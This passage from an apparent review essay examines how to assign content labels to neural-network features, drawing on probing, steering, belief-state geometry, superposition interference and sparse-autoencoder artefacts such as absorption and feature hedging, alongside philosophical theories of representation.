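Testing for use requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers remove something from the activations, often by setting a feature to zero, and run the rest of the network as usual. Harding's version removes the information about one property, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether the model performs worse. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, she uses probes as stand-ins for them. If **h** is the list of activations and *a* is the intervention, then every plausible and successful probe *g* should become less certain:

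H(*g*(*a*(**h**))) > H(*g*(**h**)).

H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. A probe that assigns 0.9 to "noun" and 0.1 to "verb" has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the intervention changes both probabilities to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Harding suggests that plausible probes should be linear and no larger than necessary.

Harding's third criterion comes closest to the downstream view. Activations misrepresent a property if the later layers, using them in the usual way, process the input as though it had that property when it doesn't. This usually makes the model do worse at its task. Harding stipulates the task, so what a model represents depends on which task we're trying to explain. She describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

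*Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition but no misrepresentation condition. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can produce robust success in a particular domain, so we can't explain success by representation alone, or failure by misrepresentation alone. That may be a good reason not to require misrepresentation when asking whether a state represents anything. But we still need a notion of error to decide whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night".

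The first two tests are unlikely to decide between these labels, or between "horse" and "horse-like outline". A probe could do well on all three. The use test requires removing information about one property without disturbing the others, but the horse feature gets all its information about horses from the outline, so removing the outline information removes the horse information too. If the network then performs worse, we can't tell which of the two it was using.

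### Labels from the output

Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and observing how the output changes:

**h**′ = **h** + *s***d**,

where **d** is the direction and *s* is the strength. An output-based label describes the change. If content depends on downstream use, such labels should capture something that activation-based labels miss.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label on about 12,000 neurons and SAE features from four language models. They produced output-based labels in two ways. The first, VocabProj, requires no intervention. It multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for possible next tokens, and GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and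 lowest scores. The second, TokenChange, fixes the feature at a high value on 32 random texts and records which tokens' scores change most.

They then tested each label against the feature's inputs and effects. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the label was right, and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. For the output test, the researchers steered the model being studied with the feature and, separately, with each of two randomly chosen features, which gave three sets of 12 short texts. GPT-4o mini had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

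Activation-based labels generally did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests, and for Gemma 2 2B it beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared activation-based labels with VocabProj labels by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests.

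| How the two labels were related | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Describing different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| Output-based label more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, and steering with it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature represents rivalry that people call a war, such as a trade war or a bidding war. This is a better candidate for the feature's content on the downstream view, because making "war" more likely is appropriate when a text describes such a rivalry. Neither "business" nor "war" would be a good label on that view.

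Output-based labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had seemed "dead" because no text in a large sample activated them, and generated new prompts from their output-based labels and tokens. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features in one part of the network (the residual stream) and 9 per cent in another (the MLP layers). This is weaker evidence for the labels than it may seem, because sentences written to fit a label activated only 12 per cent of the revived features, while prompts consisting of a start marker and a single token activated 73 per cent.

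### Detecting a word and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a single feature both responds to certain words and produces them. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most, using the same kind of projection as VocabProj. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among these 20. For the output score, they steered the model with the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

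(1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

for whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranked highest. The score is the increase in this number compared with the unsteered model.

They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between had low scores on both. Few features scored high on both.

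A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering has no clear effect, while strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

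The "primary" example shows why a feature's effect differs from its content. An output-based label might be "school", but making "school" more likely is appropriate because the previous word was "primary". Similarly, a vervet monkey's eagle call makes other monkeys look up, but it means "eagle". The downstream view therefore requires working out, after steering, when the observed effect would be appropriate.

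The low output score shows only that steering the "primary" feature doesn't directly produce the words used to compute the score. The network may still use the feature, because many features in early and middle layers may affect the output mainly through other features.

Arad and colleagues were more interested in steering than in content, and their output score is useful for steering. They counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in short generated texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features, but 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. They also tested the score on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

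| Mean AxBench score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting the model instead | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering features improved the score two- to threefold over the original benchmark result. Compared with their own rerun, however, filtering improved it by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

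A follow-up, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), tested the common practice of steering with the features whose activity correlates most strongly with a behaviour. Across several tasks and steering methods, these features weren't the best choice. An SAE can split one concept across several features, and the results suggest that steering works better when it includes these related features. So if steering with a single feature has little effect, the network may still use the concept, because that feature may carry only part of it.

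### What an intervention leaves open

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests to explain what different kinds of evidence support. If a layer's activations predict refusal, we know only that refusal can be read from that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we also know that the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. But we don't know that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model. A third kind of evidence concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt if the activations had been different.

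Joshi and colleagues conclude that neither label scores nor interventions can determine exactly what a feature means. Interventions can't do this partly because setting a feature by hand disconnects it from its usual causes. If a researcher turns on the horse feature in a picture of an empty field, the later layers will respond the same way whether horses, outlines or cows normally activate it. The experiment shows how the later layers use the feature, but it leaves open any label that would make their response appropriate, including "horse" and "something that looks like a horse".

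To choose between such labels, we also have to check whether the response suited what was there in ordinary cases. With a denoising network, we can compare the output with the clean picture. If the network drew a horse when the animal was a cow, we can see that it was wrong. But we can't use this comparison to distinguish a horse from a perfect replica of one, because the clean pictures would look the same.

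Strong steering can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. In the pentagon from the first section, adding one feature at strength 5 raises the reading of each neighbour by 5 × 0.31 = 1.55. If features normally never exceed 1, the later layers will receive a stronger signal from the two absent neighbours than they would if those features were present. The apparent effect of the steered feature may then be partly the effect of its neighbours.

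Gur-Arieh and colleagues limited this problem by steering at several strengths, matched by how much they changed the model's next-token predictions. Arad and colleagues chose a strength that balanced the intended effect against the fluency of the text. Neither method guarantees that the internal state is normal, since an unusual state may still produce fluent text. Ablation can also create unusual states. If the feature is set to zero while the rest of the layer still indicates a horse, later layers may receive a combination that never occurred in training.

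A feature may also have several downstream uses. For instance, a later layer might correct the horse feature's mistakes by detecting horns and restoring the cow, so that the final picture is right. To make that correction, the layer may first have to treat the feature as a sign of a horse. Someone who looked only at the output might miss this and conclude that the feature had never meant "horse". Examining the layers that read the feature directly would reveal this use, although it takes more work.

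Even these direct readers may use the feature in different ways. One might fill in a horse's coat, while another draws a large shadow that would suit a cow equally well. "Horse" suits both uses, but it is more specific than the shadow requires. If a third reader added a milking shed in the background, no single animal would suit all three, and we would have to specify a reader before we could say what the feature represents.

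## No single cause: indeterminate, plural and graded content

If no single animal fits all the ways a feature's readers use it, asking for the one thing it represents may be a mistake, and several philosophers and interpretability researchers have stopped asking. Some think the facts don't determine which of several causes is represented when those causes always occur together. Others think the answer depends on what an investigator wants to explain, or on the kind of system involved. A network's state might also represent several causes at once, each with a probability.

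### Causes that never come apart

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" and "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of the rabbit's life) fit the speaker's use of the word equally well, because both are present wherever there is a rabbit.

The label "horse" has the same kind of alternative, "undetached horse parts". A scene that contains one also contains the other, so both labels fit the same 1,000 scenes and get the same detection score and the same value on every probabilistic measure. Training also can't have rewarded a response to one without rewarding the same response to the other. An image of a cow at night can separate "horse" from "horse or cow at night", but no image can separate "horse" from "undetached horse parts", because a horse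 can't be photographed without its parts.

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, raised this problem in the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* Psychosemantics is the attempt to explain scientifically what gives a mental state its content. Egan wrote that the relations proposed in psychosemantic theories link mental states to cows, but also to cow stages and undetached cow parts, and she doubted that minor changes to the theories would help. Daniel Weiskopf thought the problem probably can't be solved without strong assumptions about which properties can be contents.

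Dan Ryder accepted such an assumption, as Artiga did in his reply to Fodor. He argued that a visual system that tracks objects also carries information about their undetached parts, but the most natural explanation of why selection favoured it mentions objects. Similarly, we explain an electron's motion by its attraction to protons, not to undetached parts of protons.

Ryder's answer works for horse parts but not for every rival candidate for the content. Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that primates may have evolved colour vision because it helped them find fruit, yet their visual systems may represent only red, roundish things. Being a fruit and being red and roundish are both natural enough properties to appear in a causal explanation, and so are being a horse and being horse-shaped.

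Eric Thomson asked whether you could tell if someone swapped your perception of a rabbit for a perception of undetached rabbit parts. If you couldn't, he suggested, you may be perceiving an equivalence class, a group of candidates whose differences don't matter. In that case, labels are less specific than they look but still useful. All the candidates predict the same activations and the same errors, so a researcher loses nothing by writing "horse" for the whole group. The label becomes misleading only if those predictions can later differ, as they do for "horse" and "horse or cow at night".

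In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) accepts some indeterminacy of content in his own theory. The cell that makes a frog snap at a certain place may represent a fly there or a flying nutritious object there, and "fly" could mean one order of insects or flying invertebrates in general. Shea calls the content "flyish". Perhaps the cell has all these contents, or a single one that our words are too precise to express. He doesn't choose between these options because he sees no reason to expect such a simple system to support finer distinctions.

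Using a representation in more contexts can make its content more precise. Many animals have a system for comparing collections of objects. Its states correlate with both the number of objects and their total surface area. Shea argues that the system represents number, because only number explains the animals' success across many kinds of collection. A feature that helps a network in many contexts should likewise support a more precise label than one that helps in a single context.

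The right label for one feature can also depend on the label given to another. Shea discusses a system in the prefrontal cortex that judges either the colour or the motion of a display of dots, depending on the context. One of its states could mean "most of the dots are red" or "the display is mostly red". Another could mean that the reward depends on the majority of the dots, or that it depends on the overall colour. Each reading is acceptable alone, but the explanation works only if both states concern the majority or both concern the overall colour. Someone who labels features one at a time could easily choose two reasonable but incompatible labels.

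### Content as a gloss

Egan concludes that content doesn't explain anything, and Heemskerk (2025) responds to her argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*. On Egan's view, the explanation of a cognitive capacity has three components: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and the facts about which things in the world its states reliably correlate with. Egan calls this the "theory proper". Content belongs to a "gloss", which connects the theory to what readers care about. For example, a brain state may correlate with faces, face-like shapes, and two dots above a curved line. On this view, a neuroscientist who writes that it represents faces is telling readers that the research concerns face recognition.

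Egan thinks that content fails both conditions for being part of the theory proper. The first is that scientists distinguish a system's states partly by their contents, so that a change in content would mean a change in the system itself. She argues that an edge detector in the visual system would still compute the same function in circumstances where we would give its states a different content. The second condition is that a natural relation determines the content, independently of anyone's purposes.

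The theory proper of the horse feature would include the feature's direction, the computations before and after it, and the table of scenes in which it is active. A researcher interested in wildlife could add the label "horse", and one who wanted to fool the network could add "horse-like outline", without disagreeing about any fact. Egan's view suggests that researchers publish the activation rates and effects along with the label, and say what the label is for. Whether the feature makes an error then depends on the task we have in mind.

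Heemskerk, whose maxMI theory we described earlier, accepts both conditions but argues that content sometimes meets them. His example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in macaques. They described each face by 25 numbers for its shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. A cell's response was the sum of these 50 numbers, each multiplied by a weight specific to that cell (a dot product). Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Since both types compute the same function, Heemskerk argues, Chang and Tsao must have distinguished them by content.

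One could object that dot products with different numbers are different functions. Heemskerk replies that a cell's 50 numbers come from its observed responses to shapes and appearances outside the animal, not from a mathematical principle. This reply is weaker for neural networks. A feature's activity is also a dot product, in this case between the layer's activations and the feature's direction, but researchers can get that direction from an SAE without knowing what the feature responds to. They can therefore distinguish a horse feature from a car feature without mentioning horses or cars.

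Heemskerk has a better answer to the charge that scientists choose contents to suit their purposes. As in maxMI, earlier stages must be able to detect the content and later stages must be able to read it. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. An experimenter can tell the colours apart from its firing rate, but the animal can't if all the later neurons treat any rate above 50 as 50. The difference between green and blue then isn't part of the neuron's content, even if including it would suit the experimenter. Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao mostly tested what they themselves could decode, so it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes the same thing.

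These limits exclude many labels, but they don't justify ordinary ones. In the study, "shape" means particular combinations of measured points on a face. Nobody gave "face" a technical definition or showed that the system decodes it, so Heemskerk considers the claim that these cells represent faces a gloss. By that standard, "horse" would also be a gloss until someone defined it by properties that the network can detect and use. Heemskerk and Egan might therefore agree that most of the one-word labels researchers give to features are glosses.

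### Different contents for different systems

Shea thinks content is real and explanatory, but that no single relation determines it in every system. To find a state's content, he asks what task the system performs and which of the state's relations to the world the system exploits to perform it. A system can get its task from natural selection, learning with feedback, what helps an organism survive, or deliberate design. The relation can be a correlation, as with the frog's cell, or a correspondence of structure. In a rat's hippocampus, for instance, the pattern of which place cells are active together corresponds to the distances between places, and the rat uses this correspondence to plan routes. Combining the four sources of tasks with the two relations gives eight conditions, any of which is enough for content.

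The horse feature would get its content from a correlation, and its task from training and perhaps the developers' design. Other features may need a different account. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) mentions earlier findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If later layers use positions on the circle to count days, what each position represents depends partly on its neighbours. A researcher who labelled each position only from the texts that activate it would miss that dependence.

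*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann 2024) applies two theories of content to a single system, the brain as predictive processing describes it. On that theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its models when the predictions fail. Pain and Mann suggest that these models represent the world by resembling its causal structure, while the signals between levels get their content from their function. They think philosophers should stop looking for one account of content, because cognitive scientists use several notions of it to explain different things.

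On Shea's view, a system's history and workings determine which of the eight conditions it meets, so a researcher can't simply pick the condition that supports a preferred label. Shea also refuses to replace the eight with one broader condition, which might apply to so many things that content would no longer explain anything. Conflicts between tasks are harder, since he allows that different processes can favour different outcomes. Suppose training rewarded any picture that looked like a horse, but the developers wanted the network to restore real horses. Each task would support its own label, so a label would need to specify the task.

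### A distribution over causes

Content can also be graded. In the invented example, the feature's activity changes the probabilities of the three kinds of scene as follows.

| Feature | Horse | Cow at night | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active (about 1,142 scenes) | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Silent (about 8,858 scenes) | 1.6% | 1.0% | 97.4% |

On the graded view, the active feature represents the whole first row. It is wrong if it is poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it represents don't match how often the different scenes occur. A single cow doesn't make it wrong, just as rain doesn't make a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain wrong.

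This requires something other than the current frequencies to determine which probabilities the feature represents. Otherwise it would be perfectly calibrated by definition, and error would disappear, as it did with the long either-or contents in the last section. One option is to look at how later layers use the feature. Suppose they treat an active feature as a 95 per cent chance of a horse, 3 per cent of a cow and 2 per cent of anything else. We can measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

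*D* = Σ *p* log₂(*p* ÷ *q*) = 0.35 bits,

where *p* is the actual frequency of each kind of scene and *q* the probability that the later layers assume. *D* is zero only if the two distributions are the same. These layers are overconfident about horses, even though most of the scenes do contain one. A well-calibrated network could also become poorly calibrated if someone moved its camera to a dairy farm.

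### Belief states in transformers

One feature that is either active or silent can distinguish only two distributions, but a whole layer can represent many. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether small transformers, the type of network used for language models, do this. They trained the transformers only on tokens generated by hidden Markov models. At each step, such a model emits a token and moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

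The belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. If **η** is the list of these probabilities, the ideal update after token *x* is

**η**′ = **η***T*⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (sum of the entries of **η***T*⁽ˣ⁾),

where the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting *x* and moving from each state to each other state.

One of their examples repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who knows this rule but not the starting point gives each position a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the second digit is random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second digit is 0, the third is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. It therefore has a 1/2 chance of being 0, as the first digit did, but the belief state is different.

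With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. For the Mess3 process, the theory predicts that the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and used linear regression to find the plane in its 64-dimensional activation space that best matched the belief states, and the activations in this plane reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

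In Mess3, however, the belief state and the next-token probabilities carry the same information, so the network might represent only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, with two random bits followed by a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but those between next-token predictions much less closely (0.31). The belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

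Later work suggests that transformers often depart from the ideal update. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows how the attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier tokens, changes the predicted geometry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers tend to track separate parts of a process in separate sets of directions. Early in training they do this even when the parts depend on each other, which makes their predictions less accurate. For example, a scene might be equally likely to contain a horse with a rider or neither. A model that tracked the two separately would give each a 50 per cent chance, which implies a 25 per cent chance of a rider without a horse. On the graded view, this is a calibration error, because the rider never appears without the horse.

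### Correlating with a probability and representing one

A regression of this kind shows only that activations correlate with a probability. Wet pavements also correlate with a high probability of umbrellas, but they don't represent it. To represent a probability, a network should also use those activations as a probability, so that changing them changes the output in the way the new probability would justify.

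Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in feedback* on transformers trained on the behaviour of two interacting agents. They found separate belief states for the agents and replaced one of them with the belief state from another sequence. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original predictions and those that the new belief justified. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, as we would expect if the network uses the state in a graded way. But the method didn't work for every process.

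Language models not trained on such processes show similar results. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered them more accurately than the true next-token probabilities could. Inserting a different belief state moved the models' predictions towards those it implied, while inserting a random one didn't.

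These interventions don't fully separate a belief state from the next-token probabilities it contains. Balcells and colleagues also changed the belief state without changing those probabilities, and could still detect the change in later layers. They don't know whether the change affects predictions beyond the next token. They warn that regression can find apparent structure that a network doesn't encode, and that the network may represent something else from which a probe can calculate the beliefs.

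In Jerpelea's experiment, a language model wrote ordinary-looking text while he steered the model with one of eight SAE directions arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the direction changed to one of its neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the probabilities of the eight directions with an R² of 0.49. A probe on its activations identified the current direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew how Jerpelea had generated the text. But a control network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the fit doesn't depend on having learned the order of the ring.

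Nobody knows the hidden states behind text that people have written. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them in Gemma-2-9B by grouping SAE features with related directions. A group might represent a mixture of alternatives, or each feature might cover its own range of contexts. The mixture predicted the next token better than the best single feature for 5 of 13 groups on at least one version of the test, and for none of three random groups. Steering results were less clear, because the random groups often scored as well as the real ones. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. If they hold up, researchers should label some groups of features as a whole, with a distribution over alternatives.

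A sceptic can still object that the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. We got 75, 10 and 15 per cent by dividing the scenes into horses, cows at night and everything else. If we divided them by whether the outline is present, the same active feature would represent a 92 per cent chance of an outline and an 8 per cent chance of none. In the experiments with known processes, the researchers supplied the hidden states themselves, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences.

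Their answer is that every process has a minimal description, based on the probabilities of all possible future tokens. We should expect a network to learn belief states over the hidden states of that description. The description would group horses with undetached horse parts, because no future token depends on the difference. It would separate horses from statues of horses if texts about them continue differently. But it distinguishes causes only by their effects on later tokens, so it doesn't show that the hidden states are animals and statues rather than just patterns in text.

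## When a feature fires off-label: error, interference or wider content

Approaches to content that give a feature the same label can still differ in how they treat inputs the label doesn't fit. For example, the "coffee" feature is active on coffins, which may count as an error under one approach but not under another.

When a feature labelled "coffee" fires on "coffin", the network may be mistaken. Its earlier layers may treat the letters "coff" as a sign of coffee, so that its later layers process a sentence about a funeral as though it mentioned a drink. The activity may instead be interference from overlapping features. The feature's content may also be wider than its label. If the feature represents words that begin with "coff", it is correct for it to fire on "coffin", and only the label is wrong. Finally, the SAE may be at fault, since it can pick out a direction that the network doesn't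 use as a unit.

| Explanation | Best-tracked cause | Cause training selected for | Cause that explains downstream use | No single cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network is mistaken | Error, if the feature still tracks coffee best | Error | Error | Error relative to a task, or poor calibration |
| Other features leak in | A cause like any other | Error, which training tolerated | Error only if later layers act on it | Part of the mixture the feature represents |
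| The content is wider | Correct | Correct, if training rewarded the wider response | Correct, if the later layers' response suits coffins too | Correct |
| The SAE chose a bad direction | Has a content anyway | No content, so no error | No content, if no later layer reads the direction | Use a different dictionary |

The approaches differ most on leaks. On a probabilistic theory, a leak affects the probabilities in the same way as coffee does. On a teleosemantic theory, a leak is an error that remains after training because storing more features lowered the loss by more than the leaks raised it. On the downstream view, how to classify a leak depends on how far it spreads through the network. If the next layer filters it out, no later layer treats the sentence as being about coffee, and only a researcher who reads the feature directly will see anything wrong.

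### How a leak can look like a second meaning

The pentagon from the first section shows how easily a researcher could mistake interference for content. Elhage and colleagues also obtained it with five equally important properties, each present 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the properties are topics of texts. One direction stands for violins, and its two neighbours stand for snow and skis. Each topic has strength 1 when present, and the violin feature counts as active when its reading is above 0.6.

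Snow or skis alone give the violin feature a reading of only 0.31, but together they give 0.62 and activate it, although the text mentions no violin. For this to happen, both topics on the far side of the pentagon must be absent, because either would bring the reading below the threshold. If the five topics are independent, the probability of such a false activation is

0.95 × 0.05² × 0.95² = 0.0021.

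Suppose each topic still appears in 5 per cent of the texts, but snow and skis appear together in 3 per cent. We then replace 0.05² with 0.03, so false activations become twelve times as common.

| Per 100,000 texts | All topics independent | Snow and skis together in 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Violin present, feature active | 4,514 | 4,527 |
| No violin, feature active | 214 | 2,572 |
| Share of activations that are false | 4.5% | 36% |

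The network is the same in both columns. But a researcher who labelled the feature from the second set of texts would see that over a third of the activating texts were about skiing in snow, and might label it "violins, or skiing in snow". The detection test would support this label. If the scorer always correctly identifies what a text is about, "violins" scores 0.82 and the wider label scores almost 1.

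A theory based on forward probabilities does even worse, because it would make snow with skis the best-tracked cause. Snow and skis together activate the feature 90.7 per cent of the time, and violins only 90.5 per cent, since a far-side topic can also stop the feature from firing for a real violin. Backward probability still favours violins, by 64 per cent to 38.

Later layers can't correct the mistake, because the snow and ski directions add up to exactly 0.62 times the violin direction. The layer is therefore in the same state as when a text mentions violins at strength 0.62 and nothing else. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would remove every false activation here without missing any real mentions of violins, but only because those always have strength 1. If strengths vary, as they did in Elhage and colleagues' data, a higher threshold also misses weaker mentions of violins.

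The 36 per cent is close to a worst case, because training on correlated data would make this arrangement less likely. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to store correlated properties at right angles, or side by side if there is no room for that. If snow and skis were side by side in the pentagon, they would lower the reading of every other feature when both were present. So we should expect many false activations mainly when researchers label a feature on texts whose correlations differ from those in the training data.

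When a network has very few dimensions to spare, it may store only the combination of two correlated properties, such as snow and skis, in a single direction. If that direction is then active for just one of the properties, the activity isn't interference from another feature, because the network has no separate directions for the two. "Snow or skis" would be a reasonable label for that direction.

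### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can improve a network's readings when the data are correlated, although the pentagon example makes it look always harmful. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia. They then trained a small network to compress each list of words into far fewer dimensions and reconstruct it.

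The word "Beatles" is too rare for the network to give it a direction that barely overlaps with those of other words. When it was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it very poorly. In real passages, the network's reconstructions accounted for more than half of the variation in whether the word appeared, and the same was true for the surnames of the band's members. For 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better from the passage than from the word alone. The other words helped because training had given similar directions to words that occur together.

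"December" raises the reading for "Christmas". When a passage contains all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel out, so they don't produce a false reading for "Christmas".

This makes it harder to separate interference from evidence. Suppose a passage contains the surnames of the band's members but not the word "Beatles", and the "Beatles" feature has a moderate reading. By the formula in the first section, all of that reading is interference. But training favoured the overlap because passages with those surnames usually contain "Beatles". On a teleosemantic theory, the feature has responded to good evidence but is wrong. On the graded view, the reading might be right, because it could represent a moderate probability that the word appears. In Prieto and colleagues' network, a negative bias and a ReLU suppress most false positives of this kind before they reach the output.

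*Spectral Superposition* (2026) draws a related distinction between incidental interference and structural interference, in which features share dimensions because of real structure in the data. If one feature leaks into another, a researcher should therefore ask why they overlap before dismissing the leak as noise. But Prieto and colleagues' network only reconstructs lists of words, and they don't claim it captures everything about superposition in a language model.

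### When the SAE is at fault

An SAE's encoder determines how active each of its units is. Its decoder gives each unit a direction and adds that direction to the reconstruction in proportion to the unit's activity. The encoder may leave a unit inactive on an input even though the network's activations contain what the unit's direction stands for.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, which they prompted to name the first letters of words. One unit seemed to mean "starts with S". It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. But it did not activate on "short", a word the model could spell. Another unit, active only on forms of "short", supplied the first-letter information instead. That unit's direction had only about a fifth as much of the "starts with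 S" component as the main unit's, but the unit was five times as active and so contributed about the same amount.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "starts with S" part of the "short" unit's direction mattered. Setting the unit to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

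They call this absorption and attribute it to training, which rewards an SAE for using few active units. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can cover both facts with one active unit instead of two. In an artificial example with four known directions, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one direction occurred only together with another, the unit for the more general direction failed to activate exactly when both were present. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

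The model spells "short" correctly, which shows that it detected the first letter even though the SAE's "starts with S" unit did not fire. The apparent error therefore belongs to the SAE, and someone who took the unit for the network's own representation would wrongly attribute it to the network.

Absorption makes a unit silent where its label fits. A unit can also fire where its label doesn't fit when the SAE has too few units for all the features in a layer, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) explain in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single unit on data containing two directions at right angles. We can call these "dog" and "puppy", since in one experiment the second occurred only together with the first. Ideally, the unit would learn only "dog", but it learned a mixture of the two.

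The arithmetic is simple for one of their settings, in which 30 per cent of inputs contain only "dog" and 10 per cent contain "dog" and "puppy". If the unit's direction leans towards "puppy" by an angle θ, the average squared error of the reconstruction is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ).

The error is 0.10 if the unit points exactly along "dog" and falls to its minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees. Training therefore favours a direction that the data don't contain. Increasing the reward for sparsity doesn't help, because the mixed unit is active no more often than a pure one.

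The same thing can happen to properties that merely tend to occur together, such as dogs and leads. In the experiment that showed this, the second property appeared in 20 per cent of the inputs that had the first and 10 per cent of those that didn't. The unit mixed the two when the reward for sparsity was small, but not when it was large. A "dog" unit that mixed them in this way would also respond weakly to a lead without a dog. When the SAE had a unit for each property, it learned both correctly.

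Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to a trained SAE and kept training it. If the old units had mixed in parts of features that now had their own units, the old units should shift along the new units' directions. At every width from 128 to 65,536 units, they shifted more along those directions than along random ones, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 units and below. A wider SAE has less hedging but more absorption, so changing the width alone won't remove both.

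### Different dictionaries for the same network

If an SAE found the network's own units, a second SAE trained in the same way should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired units from the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

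Only 42 per cent of the 32,768 units were shared, and only 30 per cent for an SAE with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs of the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of one SAE's units appeared in none of the others. SAEs of an older type, which penalise their units' total activity, agreed more closely.

Many of the unshared units had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its paired unit in the other SAE was barely similar to it (0.10). A high label score therefore does not guarantee that another SAE would find the same unit.

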